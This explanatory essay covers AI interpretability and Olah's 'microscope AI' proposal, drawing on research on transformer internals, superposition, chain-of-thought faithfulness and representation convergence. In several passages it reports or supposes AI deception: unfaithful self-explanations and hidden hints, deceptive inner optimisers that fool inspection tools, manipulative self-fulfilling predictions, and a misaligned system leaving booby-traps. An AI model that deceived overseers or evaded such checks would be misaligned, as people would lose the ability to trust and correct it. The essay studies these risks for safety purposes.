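# Designing AI systems whose internal knowledge people can read

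## What it means to read a model's internal knowledge

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers that no programmer chose. Its designers specify a sequence of arithmetic operations, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers in those operations, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A large language model has billions of weights, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a web of connections "that no human can easily decipher". Interpretability is the study of why such a network produces the outputs it does. Besides explaining single outputs, some researchers in the field want to recover what the network learned about its subject, such as grammar or protein chemistry, in a form that people can check and use.

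Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, explains this aim with an example that Evan Hubinger recorded that year in the post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Google Translate takes in a sentence and returns a translation. Olah asks his listeners to imagine an interface that would instead give access to all the linguistic knowledge implicitly present in Google Translate. Someone using it might find out how the system separates two senses of a word, or which regularities of word order it relies on, perhaps including some that no grammar book lists. Olah calls a predictor used this way "microscope AI". "Knowledge" here means regularities that the network acquired in training and that affect its output. Some of them may be false, and the term does not imply that the network believes anything.

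Whether anyone could build such an interface depends on where the knowledge sits in the network and what form it takes there.

### One prediction, followed through a small transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next piece. GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, with 117 million weights in 12 layers. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) traced how it processes 225 prompts such as "The capital of France is", made by combining 15 phrasings with 15 countries. Most of their measurements are averages over these prompts, and France serves here as the example for all of them.

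The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list, or vector, has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each token's vector then goes through the layers in turn. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back in:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

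At any depth, the vector is the original entry for the token plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer adds two terms, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has twelve per layer, carry information from one token's position to another's. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, suppresses the negative results, and multiplies what remains by a second matrix.

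All the numbers that the model computes on the way, for this one sentence, are activations. The weights stay the same whatever the sentence.

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the vector at the final position and a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. This sum is the token's logit. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) describes this step as finding which direction in the stream is strongest. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as likely.

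Researchers can apply this last step early, to the unfinished vector at any layer, to see which word the model would predict if the computation stopped there. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) did this for several models and found that the country's name appears first and the capital then replaces it. Lv and colleagues repeated the exercise on GPT-2 small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11. "France" becomes visible at the final word, "is", in layer 9, where an attention head brings it from earlier in the sentence. A head in layer 10 reinforces it, and then that layer's MLP moves "Paris" ahead of "France".

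The MLP's own output is harder to interpret. When Lv and colleagues decoded it in isolation, they found neither the country nor the capital, because it points in a direction nearly perpendicular to both. They also separated out the part that the attention heads do not account for. Within the plane of the two words, that part closely follows the direction from "France" to "Paris" (a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction). The MLP's output has its effect only when added to the outputs of other components, so someone who inspected it alone would have concluded that it had nothing to do with capitals.

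The final layer then weakens the answer by mixing in common words and pulling the vector towards an average token. Lv and colleagues interpret this as a hedge against the heavy penalty that training imposes on confident mistakes. GPT-2 small ends up giving the right capital a probability of only 5.53 per cent and tends to continue with a safe word such as "not", so someone judging by its output would think it had barely learned the fact. When the researchers suppressed this weakening, the probability rose to 25.93 per cent.

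### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron in an MLP is one of the numbers between its two matrices. Reading an MLP one neuron at a time works in some image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in language models. Most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to images of cats and to images of cars.

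One harmless reason a neuron can be hard to read is that the features are rotated relative to the neurons. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that responds to one recognisable thing. If a layer has two neurons and two features, and each feature lies along its own neuron, both neurons are easy to read. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, but the layer has lost no information, and reversing the rotation makes the neurons readable again. The residual stream has no preferred orientation, because an engineer could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour.

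Superposition is the more troublesome cause. Here the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions have to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of three features in two dimensions. Call them A (the text is in French), B (it mentions a dog) and C (it is inside a quotation), and place their directions at 120 degrees to one another:

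A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores an input by adding up the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A later step recovers a feature by taking the dot product of the stored pair with that feature's direction, then applying ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. The dot product of any two different directions here is −0.5, so each feature present lowers the dot products computed for the others.

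| Features present | Stored pair | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, with B at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the readout recovers it exactly. When two are present at equal strength, the readout identifies both but reports each at half its strength. A weak feature beside a strong one disappears from the readout. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and no method could distinguish the result from an empty input. If the first number of the stored pair is treated as a neuron, it goes up for French and down for dogs and for quotations, so it has no sensible name even though the storage scheme is orderly.

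A network gains from this arrangement only if its features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks kept four, in opposed pairs; at 90 per cent, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Shi and colleagues gave a formula for the simplest case, in which two features share a single number by pointing in opposite directions. If each is present with probability p, a readout with ReLU recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 75 per cent at p = 0.2 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. So a poor score from a linear readout does not show that the feature is missing.

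Real models are under strong pressure to save space in this way, because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and dozens of layers share the one stream. But it is uncertain how far the toy geometry carries over to real models, as Elhage and colleagues say. Researchers also have to estimate the feature directions in a trained language model, whereas in a toy network they put the features in themselves and can look up the directions.

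### Written reasoning, activations and stored knowledge

Asking a model how it reached an answer is easier than examining its activations, but its explanation may not match what it computed. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude, the company's model, how it had added 36 and 59. Claude said it had used the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Its activations showed that one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guide. If so, nothing in training made its explanation match its procedure.

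An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers can be unfaithful, even though this text feeds back into the model and can shape what follows. The model produces each word through a pass through all its layers, and the text need not report what happened in them. In a 2025 test, Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint swayed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions were contrived and easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that the reasoning text may still be more faithful than the visible output. It also notes that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and with how the chain of reasoning is structured.

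How much a model's written reasoning reveals seems to depend a good deal on the difficulty of the question, and the reasoning is apparently most informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, to predict a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. They compared the probe with a second language model that saw only the text so far. On questions that mostly call for recall, the probe could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the two predictors improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but a gap remained for OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

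Even then, the text can mislead about which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from each step of its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps introduced a check for errors in nearly the same words. The first had no effect, but the second, which uncovered a wrong sign in the coordinates of a point, raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

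Activations are closer to the computation, and researchers can change them to test what they do. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activated features for Texas and then reached Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that Claude used the intermediate step, but it only covers one question. The model's activations while it works on Dallas may show no trace of what it learned about Portuguese verbs.

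That knowledge is in the weights, and Olah's imagined interface would have to reach it there. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares it to a standing disposition. A model's weights link Michael Jordan to basketball whether or not anyone has mentioned Jordan, and in the simplest case the link is a single weight between two features. Lv and colleagues came close to reading such a link directly. They took the attention head that carries "France" to the end of the sentence and applied its weight matrices to the vector for a country's name, with no sentence around it. Capital cities were among the highest-scoring tokens.

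Beckmann also raises the difficulty that the same matrix multiplication can count as retrieving stored facts or as detecting a pattern in the input, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either reading. He proposes to settle cases by measuring whether one input feature dominates a given output, but this requires identifying the features first, which superposition makes hard.

### Two routes to a readable model

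Designers can respond to this before or after training. They can constrain training so that the finished network is easier to read, either by forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections, or by adding a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes predictions pass through variables tied to named concepts. They can also analyse a network after ordinary training, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. OpenAI treats the two approaches as complements. Constraining training removes some of the network's freedom to pack its features tightly, which may make it less capable. Analysis after training doesn't change the packing, so the analyst has to separate the features without knowing in advance what they are.

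## Microscope AI: learning from a predictor instead of deploying an agent

Designers who want a readable model have to decide what they will read it for, because the purpose determines how much of it they need to understand. Much interpretability research serves people who want to find a model's faults before deploying it. In Olah's microscope AI, people act on what they learn from reading the model instead of deploying it.

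In 2019 most people working on AI safety assumed that advanced AI would consist of agents, systems that choose and take actions to reach a goal. Chris Olah thought they had accepted this too quickly. According to the post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he believed that agents were the default only because many people in the field saw them as the shortest path, and he pointed out that no law requires anyone to build them. He had earlier compared a neural network to a telescope, whose user learns a little about telescopes and a great deal about the stars. In the comments on the post, Olah confirmed that it described his views accurately, credited Nick Cammarata with coining the term "microscope AI", and said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

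*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) condenses the proposal into a short procedure. Developers train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that it performs no optimisation, meaning that it does not search through options for the one that scores best by some standard. They check for this because an optimiser inside the model might be directed at something other than accurate prediction. They then use the same kind of tools to work out what the model learned, and use that understanding to guide human decisions.

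### A wheat predictor, step by step

An agriculture ministry might have thirty years of wheat-field records covering soil, daily weather, variety, sowing date, fertiliser and yield. Its analysts could hide some entries, most often the yield, and train a network to fill them in. Nobody would use the network for advice at any stage.

Once the model predicts well on fields that were not in the training data, the analysts freeze its weights and look for optimisation, which would be a part that generates several candidates, scores each one and passes on the best. Hubinger's rule is to stop if they find anything like this, but in this example they find nothing.

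The analysts then read the network. One feature is active when warm nights follow flowering on dry soil, and it lowers the predicted yield of two varieties but not of the others. When they set the feature to zero, the effect disappears, so the network does use it. They now have a hypothesis about wheat, which may be true or may reflect a quirk of the records (perhaps farmers on dry soil also buy cheaper seed). Agronomists test it in a field trial, and the ministry decides whether to recommend other varieties.

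An oracle, meaning a system that answers questions, would have given the ministry a sowing date, perhaps without a reason, while an agent would have ordered the seed. One commenter on the 2019 post drew a sharper contrast, arguing that developers have to give an oracle some incentive to produce useful answers, whereas microscopes "cannot help but understand". Another replied that a microscope needs training too, for instance on guessing the next word, so the difference lies in what people do with the finished model. This reply seems right, and it means that developers must still ask whether the training was safe, even if people use the model cautiously.

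### Hubinger's criteria, and the trouble with perfect prediction

Hubinger judges every proposal in his survey on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether people would be happy with a model that pursued the training objective. Inner alignment is whether training will produce a model that pursues that objective rather than a different one. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train the model without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the resulting system could do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. He includes competitiveness because doing nothing would be perfectly safe but wouldn't help.

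The success of GPT-2 made him fairly hopeful that training powerful predictors would be competitive, but he could not say how hard it would be to extract their knowledge, since that depends on tools that did not yet exist.

It is more surprising that he thinks microscope AI probably fails on outer alignment, given that the system only predicts. His reason is an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about what prediction would involve if it were perfect. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets it out in detail. The Solomonoff prior is an idealised recipe for prediction. To find the probability of a string of symbols x, it takes every program that prints x and adds up their weights, which halve with each extra bit of program length:

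P(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print x

A program ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times as much weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program may simulate an entire universe while computing its answer. Xu expects that some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and that beings with goals evolve in some of them. He roughly estimates that specifying such a universe would take 10 to 1,000 bytes, while the observations behind an important decision would take up at least a million.

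These beings could work out that someone in another universe is making decisions with the Solomonoff prior. They could simulate that person's world and print accurate predictions of it, which would keep their program in the sum. When an important decision came up, they could print something else to push it towards an outcome they prefer. The program specifies a simple universe and contains no instruction to deceive anyone, but the deception arises when it runs.

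Nobody can carry out this recipe, because the sum is uncomputable. Hubinger accepts that approximations with limited running time could be completely harmless. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that the beings inside the programs cannot compute the prior either, so it is unclear how they could search for universes where someone uses it. Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, because the recipe doesn't account for the predictor being a physical part of the world it predicts. But the manipulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a lot of spare computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care very much about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

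This seems a weak reason for alarm about a wheat predictor, or about any finite network, but it is some reason not to assume that a more accurate predictor is always safer.

### Predicting a choice can require making it

The goal of microscope AI is to have no optimiser inside the model, whereas the goal of many safety proposals is to ensure that any optimiser there has the right goal. Hubinger counts this as a major advantage because it avoids some of the worst problems of inner alignment, but he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate modelling from optimising.

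The wheat records show why. One of the entries is the sowing date, and farmers choose it. Suppose the analysts hide the date for one farmer, who expects these profits in pounds per hectare:

| Sowing date | Mild winter | Hard winter | Average if 30% of winters are hard | Average if 40% are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early October | 900 | 100 | 660 | 580 |
| Late October | 700 | 500 | 640 | 620 |

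If the farmer wants the highest average profit, early sowing is better when 30 per cent of winters are hard, and late sowing when 40 per cent are. A network could predict the date from habit, because this farmer has always sown early, and it would be right for as long as the climate held steady. Once hard winters became more common, it would need to compare the two averages, or do something equivalent, to get the date right. Training favours whatever makes the predictions accurate, so with enough varied data it favours the comparison. And the comparison is an optimisation:

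best action in state x = the action a with the highest sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome | x, a) × u(outcome)

Here u is a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome (for this farmer, the profit). The network runs this search to predict someone else's decision, but an analyst examining the activations would find candidates, scores and a winner, just as in a system choosing for itself.

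Hubinger expects this to happen in any world model that can answer questions like "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x". Developers would have to exclude such questions, ensure that the model estimates the answers without optimising, or find some other way to make them safe. The ministry could exclude them by deleting the sowing dates, without losing much. A developer working with ordinary text could not, because people write with purposes, and the next line of a negotiation depends on what each side is trying to get. In the wheat case, estimating without optimising means predicting from habit, which fails when conditions change. For a capable general predictor, the only remaining option seems to be showing that the search inside it does no harm.

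Even with a clear definition of optimisation, detecting it would still be a practical problem. If a model begins to optimise and becomes deceptive before the tools can reveal this, the check comes too late. Hubinger says elsewhere in his survey that it could be very difficult to build tools that withstand a model actively trying to trick them.

### Does safety come from ignoring one's own effects?

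Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a different account of what makes a microscope safe. In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he argued that the important feature is that the system does not model the downstream consequences of its own outputs. Such a system cannot choose an output for its effect on the reader, so it cannot manipulate or deceive. No agent can have this feature, since a robot, for example, cannot vacuum a floor without modelling what its motors will do. An oracle may or may not have it. By this standard the wheat network can safely compare sowing dates, because the comparison concerns a farmer's field and not the ministry's reaction to the network's output.

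Two years later, Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, examined how well the idea holds up. Training on recorded data gives it some support. When a language model guesses the next word of an old document, its guess cannot change the word already written there, so training never rewards a guess for altering the world.

That protection disappears if people act on a model's predictions while it is still learning. Byrnes imagines a model that forecasts share prices while its owners secretly watch. They buy when it forecasts a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it forecasts a fall, because they dislike betting against shares. Its forecasts of a fall therefore turn out wrong more often than its forecasts of a rise, and the model gradually stops predicting falls. Its forecasts have become self-fulfilling, although it contains no plan to move the market.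 The ministry would run the same risk if it used the network's predictions to advise farmers and then trained the network on the next harvest. One of Byrnes's remedies is to switch off learning permanently before anyone looks inside the model.

An earlier post, Byrnes (2019), *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, describes a case where developers create the feedback deliberately. They ask a model to name a promising material for solar cells, then feed it journal articles about whatever it names. If articles on pyrite are mostly nonsense and those on hematite are clear, the model might answer "hematite" because the text that follows would be easier to predict. A commenter objected that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not encourage this. It adjusts the weights to make the word that appeared more likely, and does not reward an early word for making later ones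 easier to predict. Byrnes accepted that such an answer would be illogical, but thought a system built on rules of thumb might still give it.

It is harder to say whether a model could learn to plan around its own effects if training never rewarded this. Byrnes thinks optimisers inside capable predictors are more or less inevitable, but harmless as long as their search stays within the task of prediction. Hubinger disagreed in the comments on Byrnes's 2021 post. He expects deception mainly because a deceptive model may be a simple way to fit the data, so training could find one without any specific pressure towards deception. Byrnes replied that a model unable to plan in the real world should be even simpler and would predict equally well.

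They disagree about whether real-world planning is a separate ability that adds complexity, or one that any system has once it can build predictive models and search over strategies. Hubinger holds the second view. The wheat network gives him some support, since it already compares actions by their results. But to become manipulative, it would have to apply that comparison to its own outputs, and training on fixed records does not reward that. Byrnes himself says he is only slightly optimistic, partly because a model that predicts people may also have to simulate people who scheme.

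Whatever the readers find is also an output of microscope AI, though this argument makes that easy to overlook. In his 2019 comment, Byrnes half-joked about training the model on encrypted data in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and digging out the computer to inspect it. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious misaligned system could have left manipulative booby-traps on the hard drive.

He also hoped that interpretability researchers would extract causal relationships, not just lists of features, and perhaps build an interface that searches those relationships for ways to reach a desired result. The interface would itself be an optimiser, but people would run it outside the network and choose its goal.

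### Networks larger than anyone's understanding of them

The safety check and the readout both require people to understand the network. Olah believed that people could in principle translate a network into readable code, even if the code were as long as the Linux operating system's kernel. Steiner (2022), in *Take 1*, thinks this is too ambitious because neural networks "leak", meaning that many parts connect weakly to many others and these weak connections matter for performance. Researchers can explain in some detail how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. Suppose they extended this explanation to how it distinguishes dogs from cats, then tested it by swapping the two inside the network. Steiner expects that the swap would be unreliable, because information would get through by routes the explanation had missed.

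A commenter, beren, replied that a fifth of the circuits probably account for four-fifths of what the network does. Beren also argued that deception needs large-scale coordination across the network, so people who understood the main circuits would have a good chance of catching it. Steiner answered that a language model's last 0.01 bits of improvement in prediction can involve a lot of very important processing. If so, it isn't safe to ignore the parts that contribute least to average accuracy.

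The researcher davidad shares the worry. In the discussion of his post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he describes the core problem as a useful neural network always being larger than a person's understanding of it. He is thinking of people who inspect a model for problems before deploying it, a looser sense of "microscope AI" than Olah's. In Olah's version, the objection weakens the safety check more than the readout. The ministry can use what it learned about warm nights without understanding the rest of the network, but the claim that the network performs no optimisation covers every part of it, including the parts nobody has understood.

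davidad proposes proving properties of the network instead of reading it. A model checker is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a system has a stated property. For a network that controls irrigation, the property might be that the reservoir never falls below a certain level under any weather in a given range. The proof would cover the entire network, and people would need to understand only the program that checks the proof. An untrusted AI could help find the proof, because its suggestions could affect how long the search takes but could not make a false proof pass.

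Davidad himself calls it a hypothesis that this will become feasible for powerful systems. The proof would also hold only relative to a formal description of the world and of what people want from the system. For the description of the world, he relies on a further hypothesis, that developers can train an explicit world model that a group of people fully understands, as they understand existing science. The developers would discard anything the learning system found that does not fit into human understanding. He considers this feasible for world models but not for policies, the rules by which a system chooses its actions. In Go, for example, the rules are simple, but the best play is far better than anything people understand.

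In March 2024 davidad noted that the draft had been largely superseded by Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research funder ARIA. Formal checking only partly answers the problem of size. It might show that an irrigation controller is safe, but it would not replace the other half of microscope AI, which is teaching the ministry what the model has learned about wheat.

### Competing with agents

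Hubinger called performance competitiveness perhaps the biggest uncertainty about microscope AI. Microscope AI does not help with fine motor control, or with small decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would cost too much. He thought it had a good chance of being competitive where decisions are few and important, such as in running a company or doing AI research. Keeping a person involved is cheap in such cases, and customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker because people are easier to negotiate with.

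*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and mostly agreed with Gwern's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He put most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release, though he had not entirely given up on persuading machine-learning researchers to value understanding over benchmark scores. The post also suggests that a coalition with a strong lead could stay with microscopes for some time, perhaps long enough to work out how to align agents.

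As of late 2026, neither of these things has happened. Several companies offer capable agents, and none is far enough ahead to do without them. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files, runs tests and responds to the results, making a long series of small decisions of the kind Hubinger thought microscope AI could not help with. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, and agents now do a growing share of that work, although Hubinger had classed AI research as a matter of high-level decisions.

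The argument for accepting microscope AI's disadvantages was that agents are dangerous, and people still disagree about how dangerous they are. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* came about because the interviewer was surprised that Claude Code had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. Byrnes still puts a high probability on catastrophe, and he distinguishes today's systems from a future "brainlike" kind of AI.

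His own view of pure prediction had changed well before that. In 2019, his *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* proposed that developers could turn predictors into "safe, unambitious AGI oracles". By 2021 he saw the predictor as one component of an agent. He thought that prediction alone would probably not produce general intelligence, and that developers would also need reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions.

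Developers build today's language-model agents by training a network to predict text and then applying reinforcement learning to it. Hubinger was therefore right that training large predictors would be competitive, and every company that builds such agents has a predictor it could freeze and study. It is still uncertain how much knowledge anyone can extract from one, and how much effort that would take.

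Daniel Filan suggested a test of this in a later review of *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Go programs stronger than AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, had been freely available for a couple of years. Players had learned a good deal from these programs' moves and estimated chances of winning, including which corner sequences favour which side. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside the programs. As far as he knew, nobody could even say whether they had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go that has a satisfactory theory. He could not tell whether this was because people hadn't tried. Researchers have since taught chess grandmasters concepts drawn from inside the program AlphaZero, which shows that reading a model can produce knowledge that experts lack. Go players, however, got most of what they wanted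 by watching the programs play.

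## Whether a capable model's concepts can be ones people understand

Every proposal for a readable model assumes that people can restate what a strong model has learned in terms they understand. A Go program may rely on patterns that players have no words for, and better tools for looking inside the program would not supply those words. Researchers disagree about how common such patterns are and whether they become more or less common as models improve.

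### Olah's curve

Chris Olah conjectures that models become harder to read, then easier, then harder again as they get stronger, according to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Linear regression is easy to read. It might predict a wheat yield by adding up rainfall and fertiliser, each multiplied by a coefficient, and anyone can see what each coefficient does. Olah thinks somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to express the full concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only approximate them. A small image classifier might have a feature that mixes fur, grass and drooping shapes where a larger one has a feature for dogs.

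A model's concepts become crisper as its capacity grows. Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier, and he expects this improvement to continue until models reach about human level. Beyond that, he expects concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien", meaning that features will respond consistently to something people do not recognise.

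The curve is a sketch based on experience, and the example behind it compares two classifiers that differ in design as well as accuracy. "Human level" also varies by subject, since a program can surpass people at chess and contain no information about wheat. If the curve is right, each subject probably needs its own.

Hubinger suspects that the final fall depends on who does the reading. He thinks an "amplified overseer", roughly a person working with AI assistants, might still be able to read models that nobody could read alone. But the person would then have to trust the assistants' account, which moves part of the problem to another set of models.

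Even for a model below human level, a full readable account may be too long for one person to read. Olah compared such an account to the Linux kernel, which runs to tens of millions of lines. No one reads all of the kernel, so each maintainer knows a part and relies on agreed interfaces to the rest. This works because programmers deliberately separated the parts and named them. A network has no names or clean boundaries, so whoever translated it would have to add them. Perhaps the most anyone could hope for is an account in which each page has some specialist who can check it.

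The reading would also be slow. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers spent roughly a day on each of three circuits, even though the models were small and the team had trained them to be easy to read. One of the circuits only decides whether to close a string in code with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers expect that larger models may require AI to do much of the interpreting.

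### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect fewer alien concepts than Olah does. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different learners converge on the same summaries of the world, because those summaries keep the information about each part of the world that is relevant far away from it. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes efficient abstractions as, to a significant extent, features of the world rather than of a learner's model of it. AI models should therefore arrive at concepts that make sense to people, either ones people already use or, in new subjects, ones people would eventually have reached themselves.

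The temperature of a gas shows how this could work. A sealed one-litre can of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A full description needs six numbers for each, three for its position and three for its velocity. But each molecule collides billions of times a second, and the collisions soon scramble these details beyond recovery. They do not change the total energy, and the average energy of motion per molecule fixes the temperature T:

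average of ½mv² = (3/2)kT

Here m is a molecule's mass, v its speed and k a constant of nature. For a pressure gauge on the can, three numbers do almost all the work of the 10²³:

P(gauge reading | every position and velocity) ≈ P(gauge reading | T, volume, number of molecules)

Heating the can from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10 per cent and the speed of sound in the air, which grows with the square root of T, by about 5 per cent. A network that learned to predict the pressure and another that learned to predict the travel time of a sound would have no measurement in common, but both would need something that varies with temperature. According to the hypothesis, many ordinary concepts are like this. An observer who knows that an object is a tree can predict a great deal about how it will look and behave next year, without any information about its cells.

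But which summary is useful depends on the task. You can't predict the jitter of a single smoke particle from the temperature, because the jitter depends on individual collisions, which temperature averages over. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives the example of a driving AI that learns to notice heavy clouds, because rain affects the road, but ignores planes. A learner with different tasks or senses might therefore summarise the same scene differently.

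The hypothesis also says more about which information a learner keeps than about how it stores it. For a fixed amount of gas, temperature T and volume V determine the pressure. So do these two quantities:

a = T × V and b = T × V²

For a fixed amount of gas, the variables a = VT and b = V²T contain the same information as the volume V and temperature T, since V = b/a and T = a²/b. A network that stored a and b could predict the pressure perfectly, but someone reading it would find two sharply defined variables that appear in no textbook. A line of algebra recovers volume and temperature here, but in a large network nobody would know in advance which algebra to try.

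### Evidence from separately trained networks

If the hypothesis is right, separately trained networks should come to represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening, and that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Activations from two networks are not directly comparable, because the networks may have different widths and arrange their features differently. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. They then counted the overlap:

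score = average over all items of (shared neighbours ÷ 10)

Identical lists of neighbours score 1, and random ones about 0.01. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. The team also compared 78 vision models with one another. Those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. This fits the middle of Olah's curve, if concepts are confused in different ways in different models.

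Huh and colleagues offer three reasons for convergence: fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, larger models can get closer to the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. Certain learners that practise telling which observations occur close together end up with representations in which

similarity of x and y = log [P(x and y together) / (P(x) × P(y))] + a constant

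If images and sentences each correspond one-to-one to the same events, these probabilities are equal for both, so the similarities are too. An experiment on colours gives this some support. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and separately from language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colour. This is one of the few comparisons with human concepts in this research. But a caption rarely determines an image, so the proof's main assumption, one-to-one correspondence, fails for ordinary data, as the team acknowledges.

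Several groups retested the claim in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions and recomputed the score, then counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and one measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation with a measure based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

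The surviving similarity extends beyond close neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items in each model into the shortest network that connects them, and found that stronger models also shared more of these links. The lengths of the links matched much less well. When the researchers counted a shared link at about 0.39 of its full value if its lengths in the two models differed by 10 per cent, only 35 to 39 per cent of the original agreement remained.

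A more serious challenge is that 1,024 items may be too few to reveal differences. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, but in a large one, the vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, and images and captions still matched by broad category. Longer captions helped, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

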